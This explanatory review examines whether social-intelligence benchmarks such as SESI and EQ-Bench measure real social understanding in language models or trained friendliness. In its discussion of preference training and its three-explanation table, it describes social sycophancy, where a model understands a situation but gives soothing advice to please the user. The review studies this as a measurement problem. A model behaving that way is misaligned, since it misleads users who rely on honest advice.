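# Do social-intelligence benchmark scores show social understanding in language models, or surface friendliness?

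## What social-intelligence tests ask, and what would count as understanding

Social intelligence is the ability to understand people and social situations and to act well in them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the 1920s, and computer scientists have more recently tried to measure it in large language models (LLMs). These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. Researchers usually test LLMs with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks describe situations between people, such as a quarrel over money or an awkward dinner, and the model has to explain what is going on, choose what to do, or write a reply.

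The resulting score is harder to interpret, because developers also train chatbots to be agreeable, and in much of everyday life the agreeable answer is also the perceptive one. If a man writes that his mother died last week, a model can appropriately offer condolences without understanding anything else in his letter.

### From Thorndike to five abilities

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence in 1920 as the ability to understand and manage other people and "to act wisely in human relations". Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, reviewed later definitions and found only one other that included both understanding and managing people. Some later psychologists defined it as getting along with people, and others as judging feelings, moods and motives correctly.

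Daniel Goleman, whose popular book on the subject appeared in 2006, treated the two halves together. The understanding half is social awareness and the acting half is social facility. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, drew on Goleman when they built SESI, a test for language models, and divided the field into five abilities:

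- Empathy, or inferring what others think, feel and intend: a colleague says "fine, do whatever you like", and the listener gathers that the colleague is hurt.
- Social cognition, or grasping what kind of situation it is: a guest sees why a wedding toast about the groom's former girlfriend has silenced the room.
- Self-presentation, or expressing oneself effectively: someone turns down an invitation without letting the host take it as a snub.
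- Influence, or shaping how things turn out: a tenant talks a flatmate into paying an overdue share of the rent.
- Concern, or noticing a need and acting on it: a neighbour realises that a new widower has stopped buying food, and brings some round.

Empathy and social cognition belong to social awareness, and the other abilities belong to social facility. In this list, empathy means making a correct inference about another person and does not include sharing that person's feeling.

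Some tests divide social intelligence into more than five parts. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4 categories and 11 dimensions, developed through a literature review and several rounds of expert consultation, while *SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing psychological inventory of 32 interpersonal abilities. Two benchmarks can therefore measure rather different abilities under the name "social intelligence".

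### Four test formats

Multiple choice is the most common format. Of the nine social benchmarks that Qi and colleagues compare, four use it alone and a fifth combines it with open replies. Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run, and a computer can mark them exactly. But they test whether a model can pick out a good answer, which is easier than producing one, and scores depend heavily on the distractors, the wrong options written to look plausible. If the distractors are colder or ruder than the right answer, a model can find the right answer from tone alone.

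In a ranking task, the model orders several replies from best to worst. NICE uses three replies and gives credit only when the whole order is correct, so random guessing succeeds one time in six, compared with one in four on a four-option question. Ranking can show whether a model distinguishes a good reply from a passable one, but the test-maker must justify the position of every reply, not just the top one.

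Free-reply tests are closer to how people use chatbots, because the model reads a situation and writes its own response. Somebody has to grade that response, since there is no fixed option to match it against. Extended-interaction tests are closer still. The model plays a character over many turns, usually opposite another model, and the score depends on how the encounter goes. Qi and colleagues object that these scenarios test several abilities at once, so a failure cannot be traced to any one of them. If a negotiation fails, the model may have misread the other side, or read it well and phrased the offer badly. SocialEval is a compromise. The model picks the protagonist's next line at each fork in a branching story, and separate questions test the ability that each line calls for.

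### Where the right answer comes from

The answer to a social question, such as whether to forgive a friend, depends on who marks it, unlike the answer to a sum. Every social test therefore needs an answer key, meaning a set of answers that count as correct and a procedure for choosing them.

Consensus scoring treats whatever answer most people in a reference group endorse as correct. *QEPro*, a paper on a French test of emotional intelligence for managers, describes it as the most widely used scoring principle in that field. SESI uses a version of it, taking its answer key from the most endorsed replies on an advice forum. The standard objection is that a general consensus may fail to identify people who are unusually good at understanding emotions. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) report this objection against their own early work in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT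 2*. A test-taker who notices something the majority misses is marked wrong. The key also reflects the group's taste, so if a forum's regulars favour blunt advice, the key will too.

Another option is to have experts determine the answers. In the original MSCEIT, an emotional-intelligence test for people, experts chose their answers separately. If 81% of them chose an option, a test-taker who chose it earned 0.81 of a mark. For the 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues gave eight psychologists manuals summarising the research, had them argue over their disagreements, and discarded items that still lacked a clear answer. This is probably the most careful of the procedures. But experts are few and may share the same blind spots, and a test that drops every disputed item leaves out situations where sensible people disagree, which arguably call for the most tact.

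A test-maker can also look at real outcomes, for example by asking the person in the situation what they felt. Mayer and colleagues say this approach was discarded because it suits only some questions and some people react in unusual ways. The outcome of an action is also unreliable evidence of whether it was wise, since sound advice sometimes fails and poor advice sometimes works. A test that uses outcomes therefore needs many cases.

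A human rater or another language model, called a model judge, usually grades free replies and long interactions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found model judges in 17.1% of them and human ratings in 13.0%. People like warm replies, and models trained on people's ratings may come to favor them too. Either kind of judge can therefore mistake warmth for insight and give a reply a higher score for it.

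### Is social intelligence a separate ability?

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. An early measure, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, had people judge social situations, remember names and faces, and choose the best ending for a joke. According to Weis and Süß, its scores correlated with verbal intelligence at up to .70 (where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two scores rise and fall in step) and showed no convincing agreement with other measures of social intelligence. The test seemed to measure mostly verbal ability. The psychologist Lee Cronbach concluded in the 1960s that attempts to measure social intelligence had proved "fruitless". Landy, in *History, Her Story*, dismisses the research of those decades as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with one popular test. Interest revived only in the 1980s,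 according to *Quantifying social performance*, a review of the measures.

The later evidence is better but inconclusive. In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, Bryan and Mayer (2021) pooled 87 studies. Abilities that concern people correlated at .43 with one another and at .29 with abilities that concern things, such as numbers and spatial patterns. This supports the idea that people-centred abilities form a distinct family. However, social intelligence fits poorly into that family, because its tests correlated at only .23 with tests of emotional intelligence, no higher than with tests of thing-centred abilities.

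How much social intelligence overlaps with academic ability seems to depend on how it is measured. In the studies that Weis and Süß review, written tests of social intelligence overlap heavily with academic ability, while ratings of how people behave, for instance in an interview, are easier to separate from it. In one 1995 study, the ability to read people correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (.67) than with skill in a real first conversation between a man and a woman (.54). Weis and Süß suggest that understanding a scene presented in sequence and in words demands much the same skills as an academic test. Language models take nearly all their social tests in writing, the form in which social and academic intelligence were hardest to tell apart in people.

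### Construct validity, and what training adds

This concern is about construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. Benchmarks are often weak in this respect. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

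Such evidence traditionally takes two forms, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates with mathematics. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). The simplest model behind this treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error. Applied to the present question, with only two hidden quantities, it would read:

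score = *a* × understanding + *b* × friendliness + error

The weights *a* and *b* are properties of the test. If the kindest option is also the correct one in every item, a high score could reflect either strong understanding or strong friendliness, however many items the test has. Telling them apart requires some items where the kindest option is wrong.

Friendliness needs a separate term because of preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that human raters, or models of them, prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer kind replies on average, the model learns to be kind in general, even where kindness is out of place. Xu and colleagues suggest,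 but did not test, that this causes what they call superficial friendliness, which is answering in a fixed, kindly pattern that does not fit the situation.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a user writes that a friend has forgotten to repay a small loan, and the model recommends patience. This advice is reasonable, and it could come from a model that understands the situation and acts on that understanding. It could also come from a model that understands the situation but tries to please the user anyway, because it has learned that people like soothing replies. One form of this is social sycophancy, the habit of protecting the user's self-image more than the facts warrant. Or the model may reproduce a friendly pattern without tracking the situation at all.

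Here, a model "understands" a social situation if it picks up the features that matter and uses them reliably, even when the wording or details change. Tests can measure this kind of understanding, but a benchmark score cannot show whether a model is conscious or feels anything for the people it reads about.

If the friend had instead borrowed five times, repaid nothing, and asked for more this morning, patience would be bad advice, and the explanations would predict different behaviour.

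| Explanation | When details change | When kindness is the wrong answer | When recognition and action are tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands and acts on it | The advice changes with details that matter and holds steady under those that do not | Firm advice, even if unwelcome | Good on both, in the same situations |
| Understands but pleases anyway | The account of the situation changes; the advice lags behind or follows the user's wishes | Kind advice, though the model can say what is wrong when asked neutrally | Good recognition, worse action, with errors on the kind side |
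| Friendly pattern | Neither the account nor the advice follows the details that matter | Kind advice, and no sound account of what is wrong | Weak recognition; action looks good only where kindness happens to fit |

The most direct check on understanding is to change the details of a question, as long as some of the changes should make no difference to the answer. A model that revises its advice when only a friend's name changes is not tracking the situation. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason at length cope better with altered questions about what people believe and want. They attribute the gain to greater robustness in finding the right solution, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. Whether such a gain shows understanding may be open to dispute, but on the definition used here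 it counts in favour of understanding, whatever produces it.

Items on which kindness is wrong cannot, by themselves, distinguish a model that pleases from one that follows a pattern, because both give the kind answer. For example, Zhou and colleagues report in SocialEval that models prefer positive behaviour even when it keeps the character from reaching the goal, which either explanation could account for. These items also need counterparts on which kindness is right. Otherwise a model that is always severe would pass them all, with no more understanding than the friendly one.

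To tell whether a model is pleasing the user or following patterns, testers have to ask it both what is going on and what to do, preferably about the same situation. *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark based on real attempts at persuasion from an online debating forum, tests both on one set of conversations. A model that scores higher on recognizing what is going on than on choosing what to do isn't necessarily pleasing the user. The recognition questions may be easier or in an easier format, and the 1995 study shows that people's skill at reading others can also differ from their skill at dealing with them. The direction of the errors is more informative than the size of the gap. A clumsy model should be too harsh about as often as it is too soft, while one that understands but pleases anyway should consistently err towards what the user would like to hear.

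## SESI: a test built from Reddit relationship questions

SESI, short for Situational Evaluation of Social Intelligence, is a multiple-choice test of 500 questions, 100 for each of the five abilities described above. Xu and colleagues published it in March 2024 because the older psychological tests had probably appeared in models' training text, and many newer tests covered only social awareness and left out how to act. SESI takes its questions from people who had recently asked strangers on Reddit for advice. None of the 13 models in the study answered much more than half of the questions correctly, and the researchers named superficial friendliness as the main reason.

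### From forum post to test question

The requests for advice come from r/relationships, a forum with 3.4 million members on the discussion website Reddit. Someone who posts there has to give their age and gender, describe the situation and ask a specific question. Other members reply, and readers vote for the replies they like. Xu and colleagues turned these exchanges into test questions in six steps:

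1. They downloaded the 1,000 most popular posts of 2023 and dropped any that had several updates or relied on outside links.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time, condensed each post into a three-sentence situation and a one-sentence question.
3. The same model read the five most endorsed replies and wrote a one-sentence answer based on them. This sentence became the correct option.
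4. The researchers collected two types of distractor. A question-switched distractor is a good answer to a different question about the same situation. A reversed distractor, which GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote, departs from the position of the correct answer but is still reasonable.
5. For each question they kept the three distractors that the correct answer did least to imply.
6. Experts checked the results and removed questions that tested the wrong ability, had no correct answer, or had more than one.

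In one situation, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying in the apartment for over a month, is rude and disrespectful, and has gone through the poster's belongings without permission. The question, which tests influence, is how the poster can deal with his overstaying. The correct answer is to check the lease for rules about guests, involve the landlord if necessary, and consider asking for a lock on the bedroom door. One wrong answer is that the poster may feel frustrated and violated, and should address the behaviour to protect their space and belongings.

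Nothing in that distractor is false, and it is the correct answer to a companion empathy question about the poster's state of mind in the same situation. It is wrong here only because this question is about what to do, and "address it" is too vague. A reversed distractor might be that the poster should put up with the boyfriend for the sake of the friendship with the roommate.

The researchers tried to remove easy clues. Correct and incorrect options both average about 26 words, with almost the same spread of lengths. The researchers also compared the tone of the options, using a list that rates 20,000 English words for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. The average difference between correct and incorrect options was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a model could not do well just by choosing the nicest-sounding words. But this comparison covers only vocabulary, not the advice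 itself. For example, "stay patient and trust him" and "stay safe and trust yourself" use similarly pleasant words but recommend opposite things.

### The scores

GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest, at 55.2%, followed by GPT-4 at 54.4%. Random guessing would give 25%. Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model scored 49.4%, and Vicuna-33B, an open chatbot built on an earlier Llama, scored 32.4%. These results are now out of date, because all the models date from 2023 or before and OpenAI retired four of them soon after the experiments.

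The order of the top models means little, because the 0.8-point gap amounts to four of the 500 questions and the sampling error on each score is about two points. GPT-4's lack of a clear lead is more surprising, since it was far ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo on most of the academic benchmarks in the same study. SESI scores were only weakly related to scores on those benchmarks. Larger models did not always score higher either. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version beat the 33-billion one by 5.2 points.

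Davinci, an early OpenAI model, had the lowest score, 0.4%. A model that always picked one of the four options would almost never score that low, even by guessing at random. SESI's marking procedure lets the model write freely and then extracts its choice from the text. Davinci had no training in following instructions, so it most likely failed to state a choice. Some of the other weak models may also have lost marks for the form of their replies, which reflects neither understanding nor friendliness.

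### Sorting the wrong answers

To see why models failed, Xu and colleagues drew 50 wrong answers at random from each model and sorted them by cause. They found three main groups: superficially friendly answers, question-sidestepping answers (irrelevant to the question), and excessively general answers (too vague to help). Superficial friendliness was the largest group for most models. The researchers report, for example, that when somebody had hurt the person in the story, models consistently chose tolerance regardless of how serious the harm was.

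If this description is accurate, it is good evidence of a fixed pattern, because severity should change the advice. For example, patience is reasonable advice about a boyfriend who stays for a weekend, but not about one who stays for a month and searches the drawers. However, the researchers compared mistakes on different questions, which differ in many ways besides severity, instead of varying the harm within a single situation.

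Xu and colleagues also looked only at mistakes. To show that a preference for friendliness causes errors, they would need to know how often models chose a friendly option when it was correct, and how many distractors were friendly. They don't report the number of friendly distractors. If two of the three distractors in a typical question sounded friendly, about two-thirds of a model's errors would be friendly answers even if it guessed at random.

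The categories are hard to keep apart. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a newer benchmark for advice, includes a question from someone who has fought with their partner every day for six months. The couple have two children, and the writer asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. The benchmark counts a reply as a failure if it says that both options have merit and only the writer can decide. That reply is friendly, avoids the comparison the writer asked for, and would suit almost any couple, so a coder using SESI's scheme could put it in any of the three groups.

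In such cases, researchers normally have two people sort the answers independently and report how often they agree, but Xu and colleagues report no agreement figure. Fifty answers is also a small sample, so if half fall into one group, the true share could be from about 36% to 64%. Friendliness ranked first for most models, so it was probably a common type of error, but its exact rank for any single model is uncertain.

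### Asking for social intelligence, and asking for a disagreeable character

Two further experiments address friendliness more directly because they change the model's manner but keep the questions the same. In the first, Xu and colleagues instructed models to show different levels of social intelligence. Every model they told to be highly socially intelligent scored lower, especially on empathy and concern. They conclude that models cannot "understand" what social intelligence is, and suggest that the instruction made the models friendlier and less attentive to detail.

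The suggestion is plausible, and sorting the extra errors would be a simple way to test it. The conclusion about understanding goes too far, because a person may know what charm is and still become awkward when told to be charming.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave six models a personality before the test. The agreeable version of the prompt describes the model as good-natured, cooperative and trustful. The disagreeable version describes it as more assertive, competitive and sceptical. These are the scores, in per cent:

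| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.2 | 49.8 | 55.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 49.4 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 32.4 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.4 | 51.0 | 56.0 |

All six models scored higher on SESI when prompted to be disagreeable than when prompted to be agreeable, by 3.0 to 6.2 points. A gap like this in only one model would be weak evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, also scored 5.8 points higher as someone "easily upset" than as someone calm, but most of the other models showed no similar difference, and hardly anyone would take that gap as a fact about social skill. The agreeableness result is stronger because it holds in every model, and assigning a personality cannot by itself explain it, since both prompts do that. This is the best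 evidence in the study that friendliness lowers SESI scores. Psychologists find the opposite in people. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) reported in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* that agreeableness predicted a substantial part of people's scores on emotional-intelligence scales.

The table also suggests that friendliness accounts for only some of the errors. If it were the main cause, models prompted to be disagreeable should do much better than models with no personality prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo got 44.8% of the questions wrong without a personality prompt, and making it disagreeable raised its score by only 0.3 points. Three other models gained about three points, Vicuna lost 3.4, and Mixtral gained 9.6, though Mixtral also improved when prompted to be agreeable. A short prompt may be too weak to override a tendency learned in training. Later researchers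 avoided this problem by retraining models to be warmer.

It is also unclear what the disagreeable prompt changed. It contains the word "assertive", as does the prompt for an extraverted personality, which beat the introverted one in all six models. Models told that they were male did better than models told that they were female, although the difference disappeared when the prompt only implied a gender, for instance by calling the model a mother. Salesperson was the best-scoring occupation. All of these results would make sense if the forum favoured assertive advice and an assertive manner happened to match it. In that case, the disagreeable model would score higher because its fixed pattern fits the answer key better, not because it reads the situation better than the agreeable one.

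Alternatively, the models may have understood more than they normally showed. A sentence about personality contains no information about the roommate or the lease, so a model that chooses better after reading it must already have had what it needed. This would favour the second of the three earlier explanations, in which the model understands the situation but tries to please the user anyway. SESI results can't show which reading is correct, because models taking the test never explain a situation separately and then advise on it in neutral terms.

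Models generally scored higher when the story put them in the main character's place ("Your wife cheated on you") than when it described a third person ("A person's wife cheated on him"). The facts and the best response are the same in both versions, so this gap is also evidence against reliable understanding of any kind.

### The model that wrote the answers

GPT-3.5-turbo came first on SESI, but it had also summarised the posts and written both the correct answers and the reversed distractors. Later research gives reason to suspect that this raised its score. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, and compared this relative score with the model's relative score on a human-made test. The models' relative scores were higher on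 their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score on a test is 45%, an advantage of 0.058 equals about 2.6 percentage points, or three times GPT-3.5-turbo's lead over GPT-4.

Most of this advantage came from mistakes in the answer key. A model that marks a wrong answer as correct when it writes a test tends to choose the same answer when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. This could happen in SESI wherever GPT-3.5-turbo misread the forum's replies as supporting the answer it would have chosen itself.

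More recent models have the same bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025; not the SESI team) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when the model wrote the test but a separate program graded it, which is closer to how SESI works. The bias was strongest in languages that the models write poorly and repetitively, such as Bemba and Aymara, whereas SESI is in English.

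So the bias in SESI was probably modest. It could easily have put GPT-3.5-turbo ahead of GPT-4, but it does little to explain the low scores. GPT-3.5-turbo had written distractors as well as the correct answers, so its own style did not help it find the correct option, and it got nearly half the questions wrong. It had seen the forum's five favourite replies when it wrote the answer key, but did not have them when it took the test. Those replies evidently contained something the model would not have come up with alone, which could be social insight or the forum's taste.

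### Friendly answers and misread questions

SESI's designers borrowed question-switching from an earlier test, *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), which has about 38,000 short questions on everyday situations, each with three possible answers. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The correct answer is to mop up. To get wrong answers, the researchers showed other people the same situation with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and used their replies. These had nearly the same tone as the correct answers, while answers that people had deliberately written to be wrong stood out more.

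Sap, Rashkin and colleagues also ran a check that the SESI study does not report. They trained BERT-large, an early language model from Google, on their questions, and it got 66.0% right. It got 52.1% without the question, 52.7% without the situation, and 45.5% with only the three answers. Guessing would give 33.3%, so even in a carefully made test, the answer options alone contained a fair amount of information about which was correct.

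The question about the roommate's boyfriend may have the same weakness. It begins with "how", and the correct option is a list of things to do, while the switched distractor starts with a description of feelings. A model could pick the correct option by matching its form to the question's, without knowing anything about roommates, so a correct answer to a question like this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

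A wrong answer is also ambiguous. If a model picks the statement that the poster feels frustrated and violated, it may have favored sympathy over practical help, which would be superficial friendliness, or it may have lost track of the question. SESI's instructions make the second mistake easy. Xu and colleagues adapted them from the Chapin Social Insight Test, an old test for people. The instructions describe the options as comments that "seem to offer alternative explanations" and ask the model to choose "the most appropriate, intelligent, or logical comment" on the situation. A remark about the poster's feelings is a good comment, and arguably a better explanation than advice to check the lease.

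Language models of that period often misread social questions even when friendliness was not a factor. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave the SocialIQA questions to GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, and it got 55% right. It frequently mixed up the people involved. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. The question asks what Tracy will want to do next, and the correct answer is to let Aubrey know that they are appreciated. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. It scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else. Half of SESI's situations have at least three active characters, so the same confusion could often arise there.

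A model that misreads questions should often choose switched distractors, while a model that is too soft should choose reversed ones when the correct advice is firm. The SESI study does not report which type the models chose, although the researchers must have had this information. Publishing it would be an easy way to learn how much of the supposed friendliness was misreading.

### Whether the forum gives good advice

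Reversed distractors can also make a model's mistakes look like excessive kindness. If the forum recommends leaving a partner, the reversed answer will be something like staying and talking it over. The firmer the forum's advice, the kinder the reversed answer and the stronger this effect. A coder who trusts the answer key will call a model that picks the reversed answer superficially friendly, while someone who thinks the forum is too harsh may say the model was right.

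There is some evidence that Reddit's relationship advice is harsh. The online magazine Pirate Wires reported on an analysis of r/relationship_advice, a sister forum of the one that SESI used. The analysis used an AI model to classify the most popular comments on every post since 2010. Recommendations of boundaries, therapy or breaking up had become much more common, and nearly every other kind of advice, including communication and compromise, had declined. Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, added that ending the relationship had been the most common recommendation throughout. Even in 2010, commenters suggested it about four times as often as compromise.

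Leaving may still be the best choice in many of these cases. People may turn to strangers only when a relationship is already in serious trouble, and SESI uses the most popular posts, which are probably more dramatic than most. But commenters hear only one side of the story and have no stake in the result. A blunt verdict is also more fun to read than a cautious one, so people may upvote a comment because it is satisfying rather than wise.

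Barchard and Russell (2006), in *Bias in Consensus Scoring, with Examples from Ability Emotional Intelligence Tests*, call consensus scoring especially useful when experts disagree about the correct answers, as they often do about relationships. Mayer and colleagues originally defended it by arguing that emotional expressions and language had evolved. If people share these things as a species, most of them should recognise an angry face. That argument is reasonable for faces but much weaker for whether to call the landlord, because the answer depends on local law, custom, and what the person wants.

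Fiori and colleagues illustrate the last point with an employee who is criticized by a supervisor. Hiding anger is effective if the goal is a good relationship with the supervisor, but less so if it is to keep one's self-respect and reduce frustration. Similarly, in the roommate question, a lock on the bedroom door protects the poster's belongings but might well sour the friendship. SESI's three-sentence summary leaves little room to explain what the poster cares about most, so a model has to guess which goal the forum's users had in mind.

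A test can avoid some of this by not requiring a particular verdict. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a good reply doesn't have to say whether the fighting couple should separate. It compares the two options and gives the writer criteria for choosing, such as whether there is abuse or contempt and whether both partners are willing to go to therapy. A model could meet this standard while disagreeing with most Reddit users, but a reply that was only kind would fail.

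### The missing human score

Xu and colleagues report no human baseline for SESI, which would have been the simplest check on whether its answer key is sound. For SocialIQA, people who had not helped write the questions agreed with the answer key 84% to 87% of the time, so models scoring in the sixties were clearly missing something that most people could see. A score of 55% on SESI is harder to interpret without such a baseline. The models had a serious weakness if ordinary readers would get 90%, but if readers would get only 65%, many of the models' errors were disagreements of the sort that people have with one another. The experts who checked SESI's questions removed those with more than one correct answer, which is some protection against the second possibility, but the study does not report their scores or how often they agreed.

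No one seems to have published SESI results for newer models or an independent repeat of the error analysis. A rerun would need new questions, since the originals are public and may be in training data. The method allows for this because a model can automatically turn new Reddit posts into questions. It would be better to use a model that isn't being tested.

Tests built in other ways give the general finding some support. The preference for positive behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found in SocialEval appeared in scripts that people wrote by hand, so the tendency does not depend on Reddit users' taste or GPT-3.5-turbo's wording. *SI-Bench* (2025) uses real conversations between people and scores a model's analysis of the conversation, including motivation, emotional attitude and social intent, separately from its reply. Some leading models scored higher than a human expert on the analysis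 and lower on the reply. This is hard to explain if models, at least those of 2025, have only a friendly pattern and no grasp of the situation. The scores do not show whether the replies fell short because they were too kind or because they were clumsy.

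## Whether social scores follow academic scores

Two early comparisons of social and academic scores gave quite different results. In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) tested how well language models understand emotions and found that their scores correlated strongly with their scores on MMLU, an academic benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions in many subjects. If that result holds generally, social tests mostly measure what academic exams already measure. A few months later, Xu and colleagues found only a modest correlation between MMLU scores and scores on SESI, a social-intelligence benchmark. They concluded that social intelligence is a separate ability in language models, which would mean that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still give poor advice about a roommate.

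### Why a strong model might fail a social test

A mathematics problem usually has one answer that a program can check, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right. Social questions often have several good answers. In *Are they lovers or friends?*, first posted in October 2025, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had three people read each of 1,147 film scenes and name the most likely relationships between two speakers. This produced an average of 3.7 relationships per scene. Models may well learn less about people because fewer social answers can be checked automatically, but Kim and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test this.

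Researchers have also tested whether models pick up on what people leave unsaid. *SocialNLI* (2025) used transcripts of the American sitcom *Friends*. Both ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggled with the show's sarcasm and irony. The evaluation was small and covered only this show.

Norms also depend on the relationship. Teasing a boss is riskier for an employee than for the boss's old friend. *Too Polite to be Human* (2025) varied rank and closeness in Korean conversations and compared models' judgements with those of Korean speakers. Most models over-empathised and struggled when cues to the relationship were ambiguous. Larger models usually do better on academic tests, but they did not do significantly better here, which suggests that greater general ability does not fix the problem.

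Training may also reward a habit of soothing people rather than social skill. Xu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that preference training causes friendly errors. If it does, social scores could lag behind academic ones even in a model that understands people better than its predecessor did, because that habit would lower its score on SESI but not on geometry questions.

### What twelve models can show

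Xu and colleagues compared SESI with nine academic benchmarks. Across 12 of their 13 models, SESI scores correlate with MMLU scores at *r* = 0.53, while MMLU scores correlate at 0.91 with scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Gaps like this led them to call social intelligence distinct from academic intelligence.

A correlation based on 12 models is a rough estimate, however. The usual way to find out how rough is Fisher's transformation, which converts *r* into a quantity *z* whose error depends only on the number of models, *n*:

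*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) = ½ ln(1.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.59

standard error of *z* = 1 / √(*n* − 3) = 1 / √9 ≈ 0.33

95% interval for *z* = 0.59 ± 1.96 × 0.33 ≈ −0.06 to 1.24

Converted back into correlations, the range is −0.06 to 0.85. SESI and MMLU scores could therefore be almost unrelated, or about as strongly correlated as scores on some academic tests are with one another.

The correlations also depend heavily on one model, davinci, which probably failed to state its choices on SESI. Without it, the correlation with MMLU rises to 0.65, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.90, and the correlation with DROP, a test of reading comprehension, falls from 0.76 to 0.53. Excluding davinci therefore changes which academic skill SESI scores follow most closely.

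The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because Fisher's formula treats the models as independent. Six of the 12 are from OpenAI, three are different sizes of Llama 2, and two are versions of Vicuna. Estimating a correlation of this size to within 0.1 would take about 200 independent models. The SESI results therefore neither establish nor rule out a separate social ability.

Even a well-established low correlation would not prove that such an ability exists, because friendliness could also pull SESI scores away from MMLU.

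### What EQ-Bench asked

The original EQ-Bench has 60 questions. For each, the model reads a short dialogue, written by GPT-4, that shows conflict or tension, then rates from 0 to 10 how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions at the end. In one, Cecilia tells Brandon, an art critic, that his words can shatter lives, and he replies that people who can't take criticism are in the wrong industry. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel.

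Suppose a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7. The scoring program rescales these ratings to add up to 10, which gives 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. The reference answer in Paech's worked example is 1, 0, 4 and 5. The differences are 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and subtracting their total of 4 from 10 gives a score of 6. Random answers would average about zero. On the full test, where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored highest with 62.5.

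Paech reports a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU. The table lists it with the other correlations that can be calculated from the two studies' published scores.

| Tests compared | Models | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench and MMLU | 16 | 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| SESI and MMLU | 12 | 0.53 | −0.06 to 0.85 |
| SESI and MMLU, without davinci | 11 | 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
| SESI and EQ-Bench | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
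| EQ-Bench and SECEU | 9 | 0.2 to 0.3 | about −0.5 to 0.8 |

The difference between EQ-Bench's and SESI's correlations with MMLU is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three and a half standard errors on Fisher's scale. Inconsistent MMLU scores don't seem to explain it either. The two studies do report different scores for the same model. Vicuna-33B, for example, has 24.7% in the SESI study, which is no better than guessing, and 59.2% in Paech's list. But on the seven models that appear in both, SESI's correlation with MMLU is 0.84 with the SESI study's MMLU scores and 0.73 with Paech's, so using Paech's scores does not bring SESI closer to EQ-Bench's result.

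The type of task is a better explanation. EQ-Bench tests only the understanding half of social intelligence, and does so through careful reading, which MMLU also requires, whereas three-fifths of SESI's questions are about how to act. Models also don't give advice in EQ-Bench, so they have little occasion to be soothing. A model could still lose marks for friendliness by rating Brandon as more empathetic than he is, but it would not lose marks for a tendency to recommend patience.

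The answer key may also affect how closely social scores follow academic scores. Paech chose the EQ-Bench answers, while SESI took its answers from a forum's favourite replies. SECEU, an older test that also asks for ratings of four emotions, averaged the answers of a group of people. Its scores agree only weakly with EQ-Bench scores, despite the similar format. Paech thinks SECEU is at fault, partly because of its crowd-based key. Curie, a weak early OpenAI model, scored above the average person on SECEU and close to GPT-3.5-turbo. If crowd-based keys weaken the link with academic scores, some of SESI's apparent independence from those scores may come from its key. Testing this would require marking the same set of questions with both kinds of key.

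If SESI and EQ-Bench both measured an ability separate from academic skill, SESI scores should correlate clearly more strongly with EQ-Bench scores than with MMLU scores. Across the ten models with scores on both social tests, SESI correlates at 0.73 with EQ-Bench and 0.65 with MMLU, but ten models are too few to show that the difference is more than chance.

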